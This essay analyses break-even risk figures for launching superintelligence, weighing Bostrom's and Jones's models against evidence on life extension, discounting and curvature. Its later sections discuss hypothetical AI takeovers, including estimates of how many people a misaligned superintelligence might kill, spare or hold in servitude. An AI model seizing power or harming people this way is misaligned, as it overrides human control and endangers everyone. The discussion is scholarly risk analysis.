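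Halving the death rate doubles life expectancy only if people face the same risk of death at every age. Demographers measure this with life-table entropy, which is roughly the percentage rise in life expectancy when death rates fall by 1% at all ages. As *Cross-sectional Average Length of Life Entropy (ℋCAL)* explains, entropy is 1 when death rates are equal across ages and 0 when everyone dies at the same age. Jones's model has an entropy of 1, but the real value is much lower because human deaths are concentrated in old age.

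In adults, the risk of death doubles about every eight years, a pattern known as the Gompertz law. Halving the risk at every age would therefore give a 60-year-old the death rate of a 52-year-old. This would add about eight years of life, according to the Weizmann Institute chapter. Adding 80 years this way would take ten halvings, which would cut death rates to less than a thousandth of today's.

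Jones told SIEPR that AI "might also cure cancer and heart disease", but those cures would fall far short of doubling lifespans. In a report on AI and the life sciences, OpenAI attributes 74% of deaths worldwide to cancer, heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases. If these caused the same share of deaths at every adult age, eliminating all of them would cut death rates to about a quarter of their current level and add roughly 15 years to lifespans. The next table shows the results of Jones's model for several possible gains in lifespan, with γ = 2 and 10% growth.

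| Life expectancy after launch (100 without AI) | What it corresponds to | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| 108 years | Halved death rates at every age | 8.5% |
| 115 years | No deaths from noncommunicable disease | 11% |
| 150 years | The largest proportional gain in mice | 21% |
| 200 years | Jones's assumption | 29% |

Recent trends give little reason to expect the larger gains from ordinary medicine. Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, studied 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s, life expectancy rose by about 100 days a year for men and 72 for women. By 2018–2019 the gains had shrunk to 55 and 35 days, largely because of deaths between the ages of 55 and 74. The region with the highest life expectancy kept gaining about two and a half months a year for men. Even at that pace, adding a century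 to life expectancy would take about 480 years. The Max Planck Society's *Cohort life expectancy is no longer rising as quickly* (2025) describes a study using six forecasting methods, which found that no generation born between 1939 and 2000 would live to 100 on average.

In a 2024 paper reported by Medical Brief, S. Jay Olshansky and three colleagues called radical life extension implausible this century in countries where people already live long lives. In one of their illustrations, described by the medical website Peter Attia MD, Japanese women's life expectancy rises by 0.3 years annually for 75 years and reaches 110. For that to happen, about 70% of them would have to live to 100, and 6% to 150, decades beyond the longest life on record.

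These forecasts are good evidence about how long people would live without superintelligence, but much weaker evidence if it is developed. Olshansky and colleagues make an explicit exception for treatments that slow ageing itself, and a superintelligence might discover some. Animal experiments show that such treatments are possible in principle. The Weizmann Institute chapter reports that researchers have tripled the lifespan of worms and extended that of mice by 50%. But the gains are smaller in longer-lived species, and human trials of some of the drugs tested in animals have only recently begun. Doubling human lifespan is therefore conjectural and has no close precedent in any mammal.

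### How long treatments would take to arrive

Jones assumes that mortality falls immediately after launch. In practice, researchers would have to find treatments, test them in people, manufacture them and get them to patients. AI is already speeding up the first step. The investment bank TD Cowen surveyed 80 drug-industry leaders and insiders and found that AI was cutting the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70%, according to Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026).

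Fewer AI-designed drugs have got through the later steps. Isomorphic Labs, the drug-design company led by Demis Hassabis, had not started a clinical trial by January 2026, according to Fortune (2026). But IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) lists an AI-engineered antibody that entered phase 3, the last large trial before approval, in December 2025. The company Insilico registered a 320-patient phase 3 trial of another drug in July 2026.

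Clinical trials take nearly 7.5 years on average, according to OpenAI. *AI Could Reshape Clinical Trials* (Perrigo, 2026) calls them the real bottleneck and describes Formation Bio, a startup that uses AI to speed them up. Amodei has speculated that trials might take only a year once AI designs better drugs, since fewer would fail. Teslo replies in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the main barrier to progress.

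This disagreement affects the break-even probability less than the size of the eventual gain does. If growth rises to 10% at once but mortality halves only after one year, the break-even probability at γ = 2 is 28.7%. It falls to 26.5% with a delay of 7.5 years, 23% with 20 years and about 15% with 50 years.

Longer delays are plausible because a treatment that slows ageing may be hard to test quickly. Suppose a drug made the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every eight. A 40-year-old who took it would not face the death rate of today's 80-year-olds until the age of 120. But the patients' death rate would be only 4% lower than that of untreated people after one year, and 29% lower after eight. According to the Weizmann Institute chapter, cooling fruit flies has this kind of gradual effect. But when experimenters switched middle-aged and old flies to a better diet, their risk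 of death fell within a day or two to that of flies that had always eaten it. A human treatment with such a fast effect would be much easier to prove, and would also help people who were already old.

Even an approved treatment might not reach everyone. Dattani and Trefethen, hosts of the medical innovation podcast *Hard Drugs*, include manufacturing and delivery among the stages where AI still faces biological and economic limits. If only half of the population received a treatment that doubled lifespans, while everyone faced the extinction risk, Jones's 29% would fall to about 19%. A 20-year delay and a life expectancy of 150 instead of 200 would lower it further, to about 11%, which is still more than twice what 10% growth could justify without medical gains.

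## The argument for accepting high risk to save people now alive

Jones's model counts people not yet born and gives later years less weight. In the simplest model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom instead counts only people alive today, values all their future years equally, and asks whether a launch would lengthen their lives on average. His 97% figure comes from this calculation.

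### The premises

The argument has three premises:

- Nearly everyone now alive will die within a century unless medicine changes radically.
- An aligned superintelligence, meaning one that reliably acts as people intend, could change medicine in time to save many of them.
- The interests of people who already exist are what count in the decision.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a global ban on advanced AI in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". Extinction would kill as many people as ordinary causes kill in about 130 years at today's rate. But those people would all have died eventually, so they would lose only their remaining years, about 40 each on average. The possible gain is much larger if medicine can keep people alive for centuries.

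Bostrom expects superintelligence to speed up medical research enormously. His examples of possible treatments include regrowing the neurons that Alzheimer's disease destroys, killing every cell of a tumour without the side effects of chemotherapy, and restoring worn joints and clogged arteries to a youthful state. These treatments would reverse ageing as well as slow it, so they could help people who are already old.

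The premise about whose interests count is called the person-affecting view. Bostrom's calculation is narrower than that view requires, because it measures people's interests only by the length and quality of their own lives. In the comments on the forum version of Bostrom's paper, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that living people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom agreed, but he thinks that concern for children and grandchildren, which favours caution, roughly cancels out concern for ageing parents, which favours speed. He left people's wish for the world not to end to a possible later analysis.

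That omission probably makes the break-even probability too high. If living people would give up some of their years so that humanity could continue, they would lose more from extinction than their remaining years, even on a person-affecting view. Other commenters disagreed about how strongly people want humanity to continue. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate extinction as uniquely bad when asked a plain question. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for the climate and centuries ahead for nuclear waste. None of this shows how many years of life people would give up for humanity's survival.

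### Deriving the 97% figure

Bostrom first supposes that society must either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. To estimate remaining life expectancy without it, he subtracts the median age of the world's population (a little over 30) from global life expectancy at birth (about 73) and rounds the result to 40 years.

For life after a successful launch, he assumes that rejuvenation treatments would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is between 0.05% and 0.08% a year, and most deaths at that age have external causes, such as accidents. At a constant 0.07% a year, life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If p is the chance that the launch kills everyone immediately, launching gives people more expected years when:

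(1 − p) × 1,400 > 40

The break-even probability is therefore:

p* = 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%

At a 50% risk, launching superintelligence would give each person 700 expected years of life. At 95% it would give 70 years, and at 97% it would give 42, two more than never launching. The 42-year average combines a 97% chance that everyone dies immediately with a 3% chance that they live very long lives.

The exact death rate makes little difference to the break-even probability. A rate of 0.08% gives a life expectancy of 1,250 years and a break-even probability of 96.8%, while 0.05% gives 2,000 years and 98%. In a reply to a commenter, Bostrom said he had picked 1,400 years somewhat arbitrarily, to illustrate that a launch can raise life expectancy even when the risk is high. He considers the number conservative because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases, or let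 people copy their minds into computers.

Whether superintelligence could reverse ageing at all matters more. Bostrom also calculates the break-even probability for a success that adds only 20 years of life, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to treat. People would then live another 60 years instead of 40, so the break-even probability would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%.

The table shows his results for both lifespans, including cases where each year of life also gets better. The other three rows use the same formula for the gains in lifespan discussed earlier and for a lifespan of 200 years.

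| Remaining years after success (40 without it) | Same quality of life | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48: death rates halve at every age | 17% | 58% | 92% |
| 55: no deaths from noncommunicable disease | 27% | 64% | 93% |
| 60: Bostrom's modest case | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |
| 200 | 80% | 90% | 98% |
| 1,400: Bostrom's main case | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |

If superintelligence made life twice as good, the break-even probability would be 50% even if nobody lived longer. But "twice as good" is hard to define. Health economists usually rate a year in full health as 1 and death as 0, so better health alone could not double the value of a healthy person's year. The columns for better lives therefore depend on other benefits, such as wealth, leisure or new kinds of experience, and nobody has measured how many years of life people would trade for those.

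### What the 97% does not show

Under the model's assumptions, launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy at any risk of catastrophe below 97%. One commenter took this to mean that a 97% risk was acceptable. Bostrom replied that the model "is not meant to show" this, and that saying so would risk being highly misleading. He included the calculation because he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply that superintelligence would lower life expectancy. The model ignores how a launch would distribute gains and losses among people, and it values a person's thousandth year of life as much as their next. His later models add discounting and diminishing returns to extra years, and allow for waiting. He says even these do not support any particular policy on their own.

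The same commenter pointed out that Bostrom's formula, like Jones's, treats a 97% chance of extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 97% of people. According to a footnote in the paper, the risk could also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies. The commenter thought that almost everyone would be horrified by a launch certain to kill 97% of people so that the rest could live for 1,400 years, and argued that a 97% chance of extinction is worse because it would probably leave no survivors to rebuild. Bostrom answered that there may be reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, and that some people object to very unequal outcomes even when everyone had the same chance. His formula leaves out these considerations, which supports his own warning against reading the 97% as a limit on acceptable risk.

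Bostrom's general conclusion is that people now alive can expect longer lives if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. He calls this "clear" in the version of the paper on his website but only "plausible" in the forum version. "Plausible" is the better word, since the conclusion depends on medical advances that nobody has yet made. In both versions he adds that the conclusion holds even on very pessimistic assumptions about AI risk. In the now-or-never model, it holds at a 90% risk but not at 99%, when launching would give people only 14 expected years. Yudkowsky and Soares regard catastrophe as almost certain, so they could accept every other number in the model and still oppose a launch.

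### Surgery and Russian roulette

In 2023, Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy published an article called *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*. Bostrom rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, and cites remarks that the computer scientist Stuart Russell made in Geneva in 2024 as another example of it. He prefers to compare building superintelligence to heart surgery. Without a bypass operation, his imagined patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising chance of dying each day. A successful operation would add years of better health.

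The two comparisons can involve the same risk, but they differ in what a survivor gains. A person who survives a round of Russian roulette returns to the life they had before. Success is worth no more than refusing to play (S = A), so the break-even probability is zero and any risk is too high. A patient who survives surgery may live much longer than they otherwise would. For example, if a patient would live six months without surgery and ten years after a successful operation, the break-even probability is 1 − 0.5/10, or 95%.

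Someone who accepts Bostrom's lifespans could therefore agree that a launch is as risky as Russian roulette, about 17%, and still favour it. At that risk, launching would raise life expectancy from 40 years to about 1,170.

People will die without a launch, just as the heart patient will die without surgery, but most people are much further from death than the patient is. Someone with 40 years left is more like a healthy person in their thirties, who would normally refuse dangerous surgery. Bostrom's model justifies the risk by the huge gain in lifespan, not by how near death is. If the operation added only 20 years, someone with 40 years left should refuse it at any risk above 33%.

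A heart surgeon can also tell the patient how earlier operations turned out, but nobody has ever launched a superintelligence. The chance of success and the benefits of success are therefore much less certain than in surgery.

People also cannot opt out of the risk of extinction the way a patient can refuse an operation. Kulveit objected that the surgery comparison puts a social planner in the patient's place. Bostrom replied that analysing the trade-offs can inform the decision no matter who makes it, and that the real decision process will probably not be fully legitimate. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not show that anyone may act on the result without other people's consent.

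### From future generations to living people

The argument departs sharply from Bostrom's best-known work. His *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) already asked whether society should speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. It stressed that designers must give a superintelligence human-friendly motives, because it might become too powerful to stop. His *Astronomical Waste* (2003) counted future people too, and argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made humanity's survival more likely.

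His 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* implies a far lower limit on acceptable risk than the person-affecting model's 97.1%. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!* (2026), quotes its claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least 100 million lives. At that rate, saving all 8 billion people now alive would justify an extra risk of less than one in a million. Even if each life of 1,400 years counted as 35 ordinary lives, the limit would be about one in 36,000.

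Others had made parts of the living-people argument before Bostrom's paper appeared in 2026. Binder found in 2021 that selfish actors should accept higher risks than humanity as a whole. In 2025, Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, was among those who opposed delay out of concern for people now alive. According to Häggström, Bostrom hinted at the accelerationist position that October in an interview with the Swedish memory champion Jonas von Essen. Häggström suggests that Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* may have been an earlier hint, since it argues that life could remain meaningful after superintelligence removed the need to work.

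One supporter, commenting on Bostrom's forum post, goes further than Bostrom. He argues that pausing AI would gravely harm billions of people by delaying cures, and that their interests shouldn't be treated as negligible next to those of more than 10²³ possible future people. He compares a government that forces companies to pause to someone holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. An opponent replied that people who die waiting for a cure miss a benefit, and that the disease is responsible for their deaths. This distinction affects who is to blame, but not a calculation of expected years, in which a year lost to a late cure counts the same as a year lost to extinction. The supporter also concedes that his case for speeding up AI depends largely on the risk being low, so his position is much more moderate in practice than one might expect from the 97% figure.

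Bostrom denies that he has adopted the person-affecting view. He calls it one possible part of a more complex moral position, and says that philosophers often work out what follows from a view without endorsing it. He had planned to analyse future generations in the same paper, but left them for later work that "might never get done". Häggström considers this a convenient way to avoid responsibility for reckless conclusions, and fears that policymakers and AI executives will use the paper to justify developing AI faster.

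The paper identifies its perspective in its title and abstract, but the abstract also compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition without limiting the comparison to that perspective. The comparison fits individual people, who will all die, but not humanity, which can outlive everyone now alive. Readers who overlook this difference could easily mistake a conclusion about living people for one about what society should do.

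### Whether superintelligence is the only route to long lives

The now-or-never model assumes that people who forgo superintelligence will live only another 40 years. Several commenters objected that people might live much longer without it. Some proposed ordinary ageing research, or less general AI systems that work on medicine. Others suggested enhancing human intelligence, which Yudkowsky and Soares also favour.

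Suppose there is a chance, L, that one of these routes would give people now alive the same 1,400 years without superintelligence. The value of the alternative rises to 40 + 1,360L, and the break-even probability becomes:

p* = 97.1% × (1 − L)

| Chance of equally long lives without superintelligence | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97.1% |
| 10% | 87.4% |
| 25% | 72.9% |
| 50% | 48.6% |
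| 90% | 9.7% |

One commenter complained that the paper models the rate of safety progress in great detail but never estimates the chance of a medical breakthrough without superintelligence. Bostrom examines what would happen if death rates fell before a launch, and agrees that effective anti-ageing treatments could justify a much longer wait. When pressed about the prospects for such treatments, he offered no numbers but added that technical progress has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

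The slow rise in life expectancy and the lack of any precedent in mammals suggest that L is low if medicine continues at its present pace. Specialised AI makes the estimate less certain, and young people have many decades in which a breakthrough could help them. But even if L were 25%, the break-even probability would stay above 70%, so this objection alone does not defeat the argument for someone who accepts the 1,400-year figure. The objection matters more if superintelligence would bring only modest gains. If success added 20 years, and ordinary medicine would have added ten of those anyway, the break-even probability would fall from 33.3% to 16.7%.

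Another possible route is cryonics, which means preserving people at very low temperatures after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Forum user quetzal_rainbow pointed out that Bostrom's reasoning also works as an argument for cryonics. Someone who would accept a high chance of death for a small chance of living for centuries should be even keener on cryonics, because it begins after death, so if it failed they would lose money but no years of life. It also puts nobody else at risk.

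Bostrom agreed that better cryonics or longevity medicine would be a reason to wait longer before launching superintelligence. He thinks there is a reasonable chance that existing cryonics methods preserve people well enough, and have for decades. But very few people sign up, and he thinks the social obstacles are formidable, partly because preservation cuts people off from the society they know. He wrote that longevity treatments would be easier to accept, but that high prices could limit their global effect.

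The effect of cryonics on the break-even probability depends heavily on how many people use it. If everyone signed up and had a 10% chance of being revived and living 1,400 more years, not launching would be worth 40 + 140 = 180 years, and the break-even probability would fall from 97.1% to 87%. If only 1% of people signed up, it would fall to 97.0%. Low uptake is a good reason to expect little from cryonics as things stand, but a weaker reason to leave it out of a comparison of policies, because a society prepared to risk everyone's life for longevity could also pay for preservation and encourage people to use it.

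If the choice is between building superintelligence now and never building it, choosing never might also make cryonics useless, because reviving people might require superintelligence. Cryonics would be much more valuable if society planned to launch superintelligence later, because people who died in the meantime could still benefit. Bostrom adds that war, engineered pandemics or social collapse could destroy civilisation before any of these alternatives worked. These events could also end the care that preserved bodies need.

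### Whether success would benefit everyone

Bostrom's model also assumes that everyone receives the longer life. Another commenter asked what would happen if only the world's roughly 3,000 billionaires did. Average life expectancy would then rise by about four and a half hours, and the break-even probability would be about one in 78,000.

Less extreme inequality than in that example would also lower the break-even probability. If 10% of people received the treatments and the rest gained nothing, average life expectancy would be 176 years and the break-even probability would be 77%. If only 1% received them, the break-even probability would be 25%. These averages also hide a conflict of interest, since people who received nothing would have a break-even probability of zero.

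Some commenters worried that a few powerful people could control superintelligence and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. Others doubted this, because machines that did every job better than humans would remove the economic reason for forced labour. But the lack of an economic reason would not stop someone who wanted domination or enjoyed cruelty. Bostrom's formula allows only positive values for the quality of life after a launch, so it cannot represent survival that is worse than death.

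Very long lifespans would make such an outcome much worse. Suppose that, if humanity survived a launch, people would live for 1,400 years whether or not they were in servitude, and that a year of servitude were as bad as an ordinary year is good. A 25% chance of servitude if humanity survived would lower the break-even probability only slightly, to 94%. But if a year of servitude were ten times as bad, a chance of about 9% would make launching worse than never launching, even with no risk of extinction.

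## Which assumptions move the person-affecting figure most

Bostrom's break-even probability for people now alive is 97%, and other assumptions change it little as long as distant years count as much as next year. Living 1,400 years instead of 40 is such a large gain that even a small part of it would justify a high risk. Discounting later years at 3%, Bostrom's medium rate, lowers the figure to 44% and makes most other assumptions matter much more.

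The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. The figures are calculated from Bostrom's formulas, extended to cases he does not model.

| Assumption changed | No discounting | 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| None (1,400 years after success, 40 without a launch) | 97% | 44% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 99% | 72% |
| Extra years lose value (curvature of 0.26) | 93% | 35% |
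| Remaining lifetimes are spread evenly from 0 to 80 years | 97% | 36% |
| The person has 10 years left | 99% | 76% |
| The person has 60 years left | 96% | 34% |
| Success adds only 20 years | 33% | 15% |
| Treatments arrive 20 years after launch | 95% | 21% |
| Success has a 10% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives | 77% | 7% |
| Success has a 1% chance of bringing 1,400-year lives | 25% | 0.8% |
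| A hostile AI spares half of humanity (tolerable chance of takeover) | 99% | 61% |
| A tenth of failures are lasting servitude, ten times as bad as ordinary life is good | 49% | 22% |

### How discounting shrinks the gain

With a discount rate ρ, the break-even probability is:

p* = 1 − (q₀/q₁) × (m₁ + ρ)/(m₀ + ρ)

Here q₀ and q₁ are the quality of life before and after a launch. The mortality rates are m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5% a year, and m₁ = 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. At a discount rate of 3%, an ordinary remaining life is worth 1/0.055 = 18.2 discounted years, and life after a successful launch is worth 1/0.0307 = 32.6. Success is then less than twice as good as never launching, compared with 35 times as good without discounting. The break-even probability is 1 − 18.2/32.6, or 44%. That probability rises to 61% at Bostrom's low rate of 1.5% and falls to 32% at his high rate of 5%.

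Bostrom does not report these percentages, but they are consistent with his results on timing. In his model, when safety never improves and the discount rate is 3%, it is best to launch immediately if the risk is 20% and never to launch if it is 50%.

At a 3% discount rate, the first century accounts for 95% of the value of a 1,400-year life, so the exact lifespan hardly matters. Immortality would raise the break-even probability only from 44% to 45%, and a life expectancy of 200 years would lower it to 36%.

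With discounting, the break-even probability also depends on when people would die without superintelligence. Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year gives the right average of 40 remaining years but implies too many early deaths, since his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is less than 0.8% of the world's population a year. The model therefore underestimates how much of the next few decades people would live through without a launch, and those years count most under discounting. If remaining lifetimes were spread evenly between 0 and 80 years, the average would still be 40, but the break-even probability at a 3% discount rate would be 36% instead of 44%.

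The right discount rate is hard to infer from behaviour. Bostrom gives the example of a person who resolves to swim but hesitates to get into cold water, which would imply a discount rate of around 50% per minute. People do not apply such a rate to their pensions, so choices about the next few minutes or years are weak evidence of how much they care about their lives centuries from now. The choice of discount rate is also partly ethical, because a planner could give every year of a person's life equal weight even if that person is impatient.

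### Quality of life and age

Discounting makes the quality of life after a launch matter more than its length. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even probability is 44% for a 1,400-year life at today's quality, 50% if quality doubles but lifespan doesn't change, and 72% if quality doubles and life lasts 1,400 years. But if each year after a launch were worth less than about 56% of a year today, a 1,400-year life would not justify any risk.

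The break-even probability is also lower for people with more years left to live. At a 3% discount rate, it is 76% for someone with 10 years left and 34% for someone with 60, so a launch with a 50% risk would be a good gamble only for the first person. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor can rationally accept more risk than healthy, comfortable people, because they have less to lose.

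Prioritarian ethical theories give extra weight to benefits for the worst off. If half of a population had 10 years left to live and half had 60, the break-even probability for the whole group would be 55%. Giving double weight to the interests of those with 10 years left would raise it to 62%. The two halves' interests would still conflict, because that risk is far above the break-even probability for those with 60 years left.

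### Whether extra years lose value

At a 3% discount rate and with doubled quality of life, never launching is worth 0.279 times as much as success, so the break-even probability is 1 − 0.279, or 72%. With Bostrom's curvature of 0.26 over years of life, that ratio is raised to the power of 0.74 and becomes 0.389, so the break-even probability falls to 61%.

Jones's γ applies to consumption, so doubling the number of years doubles their total value before discounting, however high γ is. Bostrom's applies to years of life, and with a γ of 0.26, doubling the number of years multiplies their value by only 1.67. A person could consistently have a γ of 2 for money and 0.26 for years of life.

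Bostrom's formula also stops working when γ is 1 or more, because immediate death then becomes infinitely bad and no number of extra years would justify any risk of it. Jones can use higher values of γ because his model counts death as a loss of years of utility rather than as a year lived with zero consumption.

#### The evidence for a curvature of 0.26

Bostrom finds that health economists' estimates of curvature typically fall between 0.15 and 0.35. The blog Healthcare Economist reports an exponent of about 0.75 for years of life, which corresponds to a curvature of about 0.25.

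One way to estimate curvature is to offer people gambles. *The Validity of QALYs Under Non-Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt and Pinto, 2005) describes an earlier study of testicular cancer patients by Stiggelbout and colleagues. The median patient was indifferent between four years of good health for certain and a treatment with an equal chance of ten years or immediate death. If that patient reasoned by expected utility, the answer implies a curvature of about 0.24. But the same answer also fits a person who values every year equally and treats a 50% chance as though it were 40%.

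Bleichrodt and Pinto designed questions that avoid this ambiguity. They asked people to compare two options whose results depended on which of two situations was true, such as which disease a patient had. One option gave 55 years in the first situation and zero in the second. The other gave 45 years in the first, and people said how many years it would have to give in the second to be equally good. The next question used their answer in place of the zero.

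Each answer added an amount of life that was worth as much to the person as the difference between 45 and 55 years in the first situation. Any distortion of the probabilities affected every step equally. The results showed that additional years lose value, since the steps would have been equally long if all years had equal value.

Another study used choices without gambling. In *A Test of the Predictive Validity of Non-linear QALY Models*, Abellán Perpiñán, Pinto Prades and colleagues surveyed nearly 1,300 people in Spain. They asked 977 of these people to imagine living for ten years in various states of health, and to say how many years in full health would be just as good. They then asked 300 others about lives that combined the same states with periods of full health.

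The researchers tested which curve best predicted the second group's answers from the first group's. The best was a power curve with an exponent of 0.65, or a curvature of 0.35. With that curvature, Bostrom's 61% would fall to 56%. The published version, *Towards a better QALY model* (2006), also found that the power curve clearly beat a straight line.

These answers may partly reflect impatience, because extra years of life lie further in the future. Abellán Perpiñán and colleagues note that the exponent can combine attitudes to risk, time preference and the falling value of extra years. Bostrom applies the curvature after discounting at 3%, so he may be counting impatience twice. If so, the break-even probability with doubled quality of life is between 61% and 72%.

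#### Applying the estimates to lives of centuries

The estimates come from questions about lifetimes of ten years or a few decades. Applying them to 1,400 years assumes that the same curve continues far beyond that range. A power curve implies, for example, that someone who would give up one year out of ten to be cured of an illness would also give up 140 years out of 1,400. *On the (not so) constant proportional trade-off in TTO* (Attema and Brouwer, 2010) describes the evidence for such constant proportions as mixed.

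Bostrom also tries an exponential curve, which puts an upper limit on the value of a life. He chooses its parameter so that it shows the same aversion to risk as the power curve at about 65 discounted years, the value of success if quality of life doubles. Without discounting, the power curve makes a 1,400-year life worth 14 times as much as a 40-year one, while the exponential curve makes it worth only about seven times as much. The break-even probability is still high in both cases, at 93% with the power curve and 85% with the exponential, so the shape of the curve matters less than one might expect, unless extra years stop having value altogether.

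Bostrom considers a view he calls the "full cup", which holds that dying before about 70 is bad but living much longer adds little. Suppose a 33-year-old can expect to live 35 of the 37 years until 70, and successful superintelligence would guarantee all 37. If later years counted for nothing, the break-even probability would be 1 − 35/37, or about 5%.

Bostrom rejects this view because he thinks people confuse old age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that life stays valuable well past 70, even in poor health, but it does not show how much a healthy person would value a fifth or tenth century of life.

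### When success may not bring long lives

Bostrom's simple model assumes that a launch without catastrophe always brings 1,400-year lives. If it had only a 10% chance of doing so and otherwise changed nothing, the break-even probability would fall to 77%. With a 1% chance, it would fall to 25%. These figures are the same as when only 10% or 1% of people receive the treatments.

Without discounting, the chance of long lives has to fall to about 3% before the break-even probability drops to 50%. At a 3% discount rate, doubts about whether medicine will deliver long lives have a much larger effect. A long life is then worth only 14.4 discounted years more than the 18.2 that people already have, so a 10% chance of one adds 1.4 years and justifies a 7% risk of catastrophe. A 1% chance justifies a risk of less than 1%.

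The effect of delays also depends on the discount rate. If researchers took 20 years after the launch to develop treatments, and death rates stayed the same until then, the undiscounted figure would only fall from 97% to 95%. At a 3% discount rate, it would fall from 44% to 21%, because many people would die before the treatments arrived and the survivors would benefit later. Good evidence about how soon medicine would improve is therefore important mainly to people who discount the future.

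### AI takeovers that leave survivors

The break-even probability refers to extinction, but a misaligned superintelligence that seized power might not kill everyone. Bostrom points out that the tolerable chance of misaligned superintelligence could therefore be higher than the tolerable chance of extinction. He suggests that the tolerable chance of misalignment could plausibly be as high as 100%.

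Let U₁ be the value of success, U₀ the value of not launching, s the share of people who survive a takeover and W the value of a survivor's remaining life. If a launch leads either to success or to a takeover, the highest tolerable chance of takeover is:

t* = (U₁ − U₀) / (U₁ − sW)

Suppose half of humanity survives and lives out an ordinary lifespan at today's quality. At a 3% discount rate, the tolerable chance of takeover is 14.4/(32.6 − 9.1), or 61%, compared with 44% if everyone dies. If only a tenth of people survive, it is 47%. It reaches 100% only when sW is at least U₀, meaning people would be no worse off on average after a takeover than if nobody had launched superintelligence. Bostrom's suggestion therefore requires a hostile AI to give survivors much longer or better lives. Without discounting, the tolerable chance would reach 100% if 3% of people survived and lived for 1,400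 years.

We have no direct evidence about how many people would survive an AI takeover, only informal estimates. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would kill about half of all people on average and has about a 25% chance of causing extinction. He argues that an AI that controlled the world's industry would give up very little by keeping humans alive. Doing so would probably delay its expansion into space by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

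Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to use the resources needed to keep people alive. He still expects many deaths, because killing people might help an AI gain or keep power. In a 2023 comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano similarly put the chance that a takeover would involve billions of deaths closer to 50% than 99%.

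Others expect far fewer survivors. One reader of Greenblatt's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gave at most a 10% to 15% chance that an AI would care about humans even a little. Another critic, commenting on the forum version, pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be an entire galaxy, and argued that an AI that slightly preferred some other use for it would have no reason to save Earth. Greenblatt replied that by caring a little he meant being willing to spend a small share of one's resources on others, however rich one is.

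Another objection was that coup leaders need people to govern, but an AI would not. Greenblatt answered that an AI could build up power gradually, and that mass killing might provoke resistance before the AI was secure.

Greenblatt's case also depends partly on the possibility that aliens, or other distant beings who care about humans, would reward the AI for sparing people. Bostrom excludes such considerations as too "arcane". A reader who also excludes them would expect fewer survivors than Greenblatt does.

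### Failures worse than death

Survival would not always be an improvement on extinction. Suppose that a share f of failures leave people in a state worse than death, such as lasting servitude, and that the rest kill everyone. Let V be how far below zero that state falls, with death at zero. If p is the chance of any failure, launching is worth (1 − p)U₁ − pfV. Setting this equal to U₀ gives:

p* = (U₁ − U₀) / (U₁ + fV)

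For example, suppose one failure in ten led to 1,400 years of servitude, and each year of it were ten times as bad as an ordinary year is good. V would then be 14,000 and fV would be 1,400. The break-even probability would be 1,360/2,800, or 49%, half of what it would be if every failure meant extinction. It would also be about 49% if 1% of failures led to the same 1,400 years of servitude, but each year were 100 times as bad as an ordinary year is good. If the servitude in the first example lasted only 40 years, the break-even probability would be 94%.

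Health economists measure states worse than death. In the Spanish survey, if people considered an illness worse than death, interviewers asked them to divide ten years between the illness and full health so that the whole period was no better or worse than dying at once. Someone who needed nine years of full health to make up for one year of illness would rate the illness at −9. A value of −10 for a year of servitude is therefore not far-fetched, but the survey asked about illness, not captivity, and answers for a single year may not apply to centuries.

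The share of failures that would be worse than death is even less certain. Greenblatt thinks an AI is unlikely to actively want to kill or harm people, though he mentions that it might mistreat them to threaten others who cared about them. He estimates that, after a takeover, there is about an 8% chance that such motives would lead to many deaths, but he does not separately estimate the chance of outcomes worse than death. His estimate also leaves out servitude under people who control an obedient AI.

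### Which inputs researchers can measure

Demographic data on life expectancy and ages at death could replace Bostrom's constant death rate. Surveys can narrow the range for curvature, at least for lifetimes of several decades. The break-even probability at a 3% discount rate with doubled quality of life varies only from 66% to 56% across Bostrom's curvature range of 0.15 to 0.35.

The inputs with larger effects are harder to measure. Researchers could ask people how many years of ordinary life they would exchange for a shorter but better one, but nobody can yet describe life after superintelligence well enough for the answers to be reliable. Clinical trials of treatments to slow ageing in humans would help to estimate the chance of very long lives, but they could not show what a superintelligence would discover. The discount rate depends partly on ethics, and the outcomes of a takeover depend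 on the motives of an AI that has not been built.

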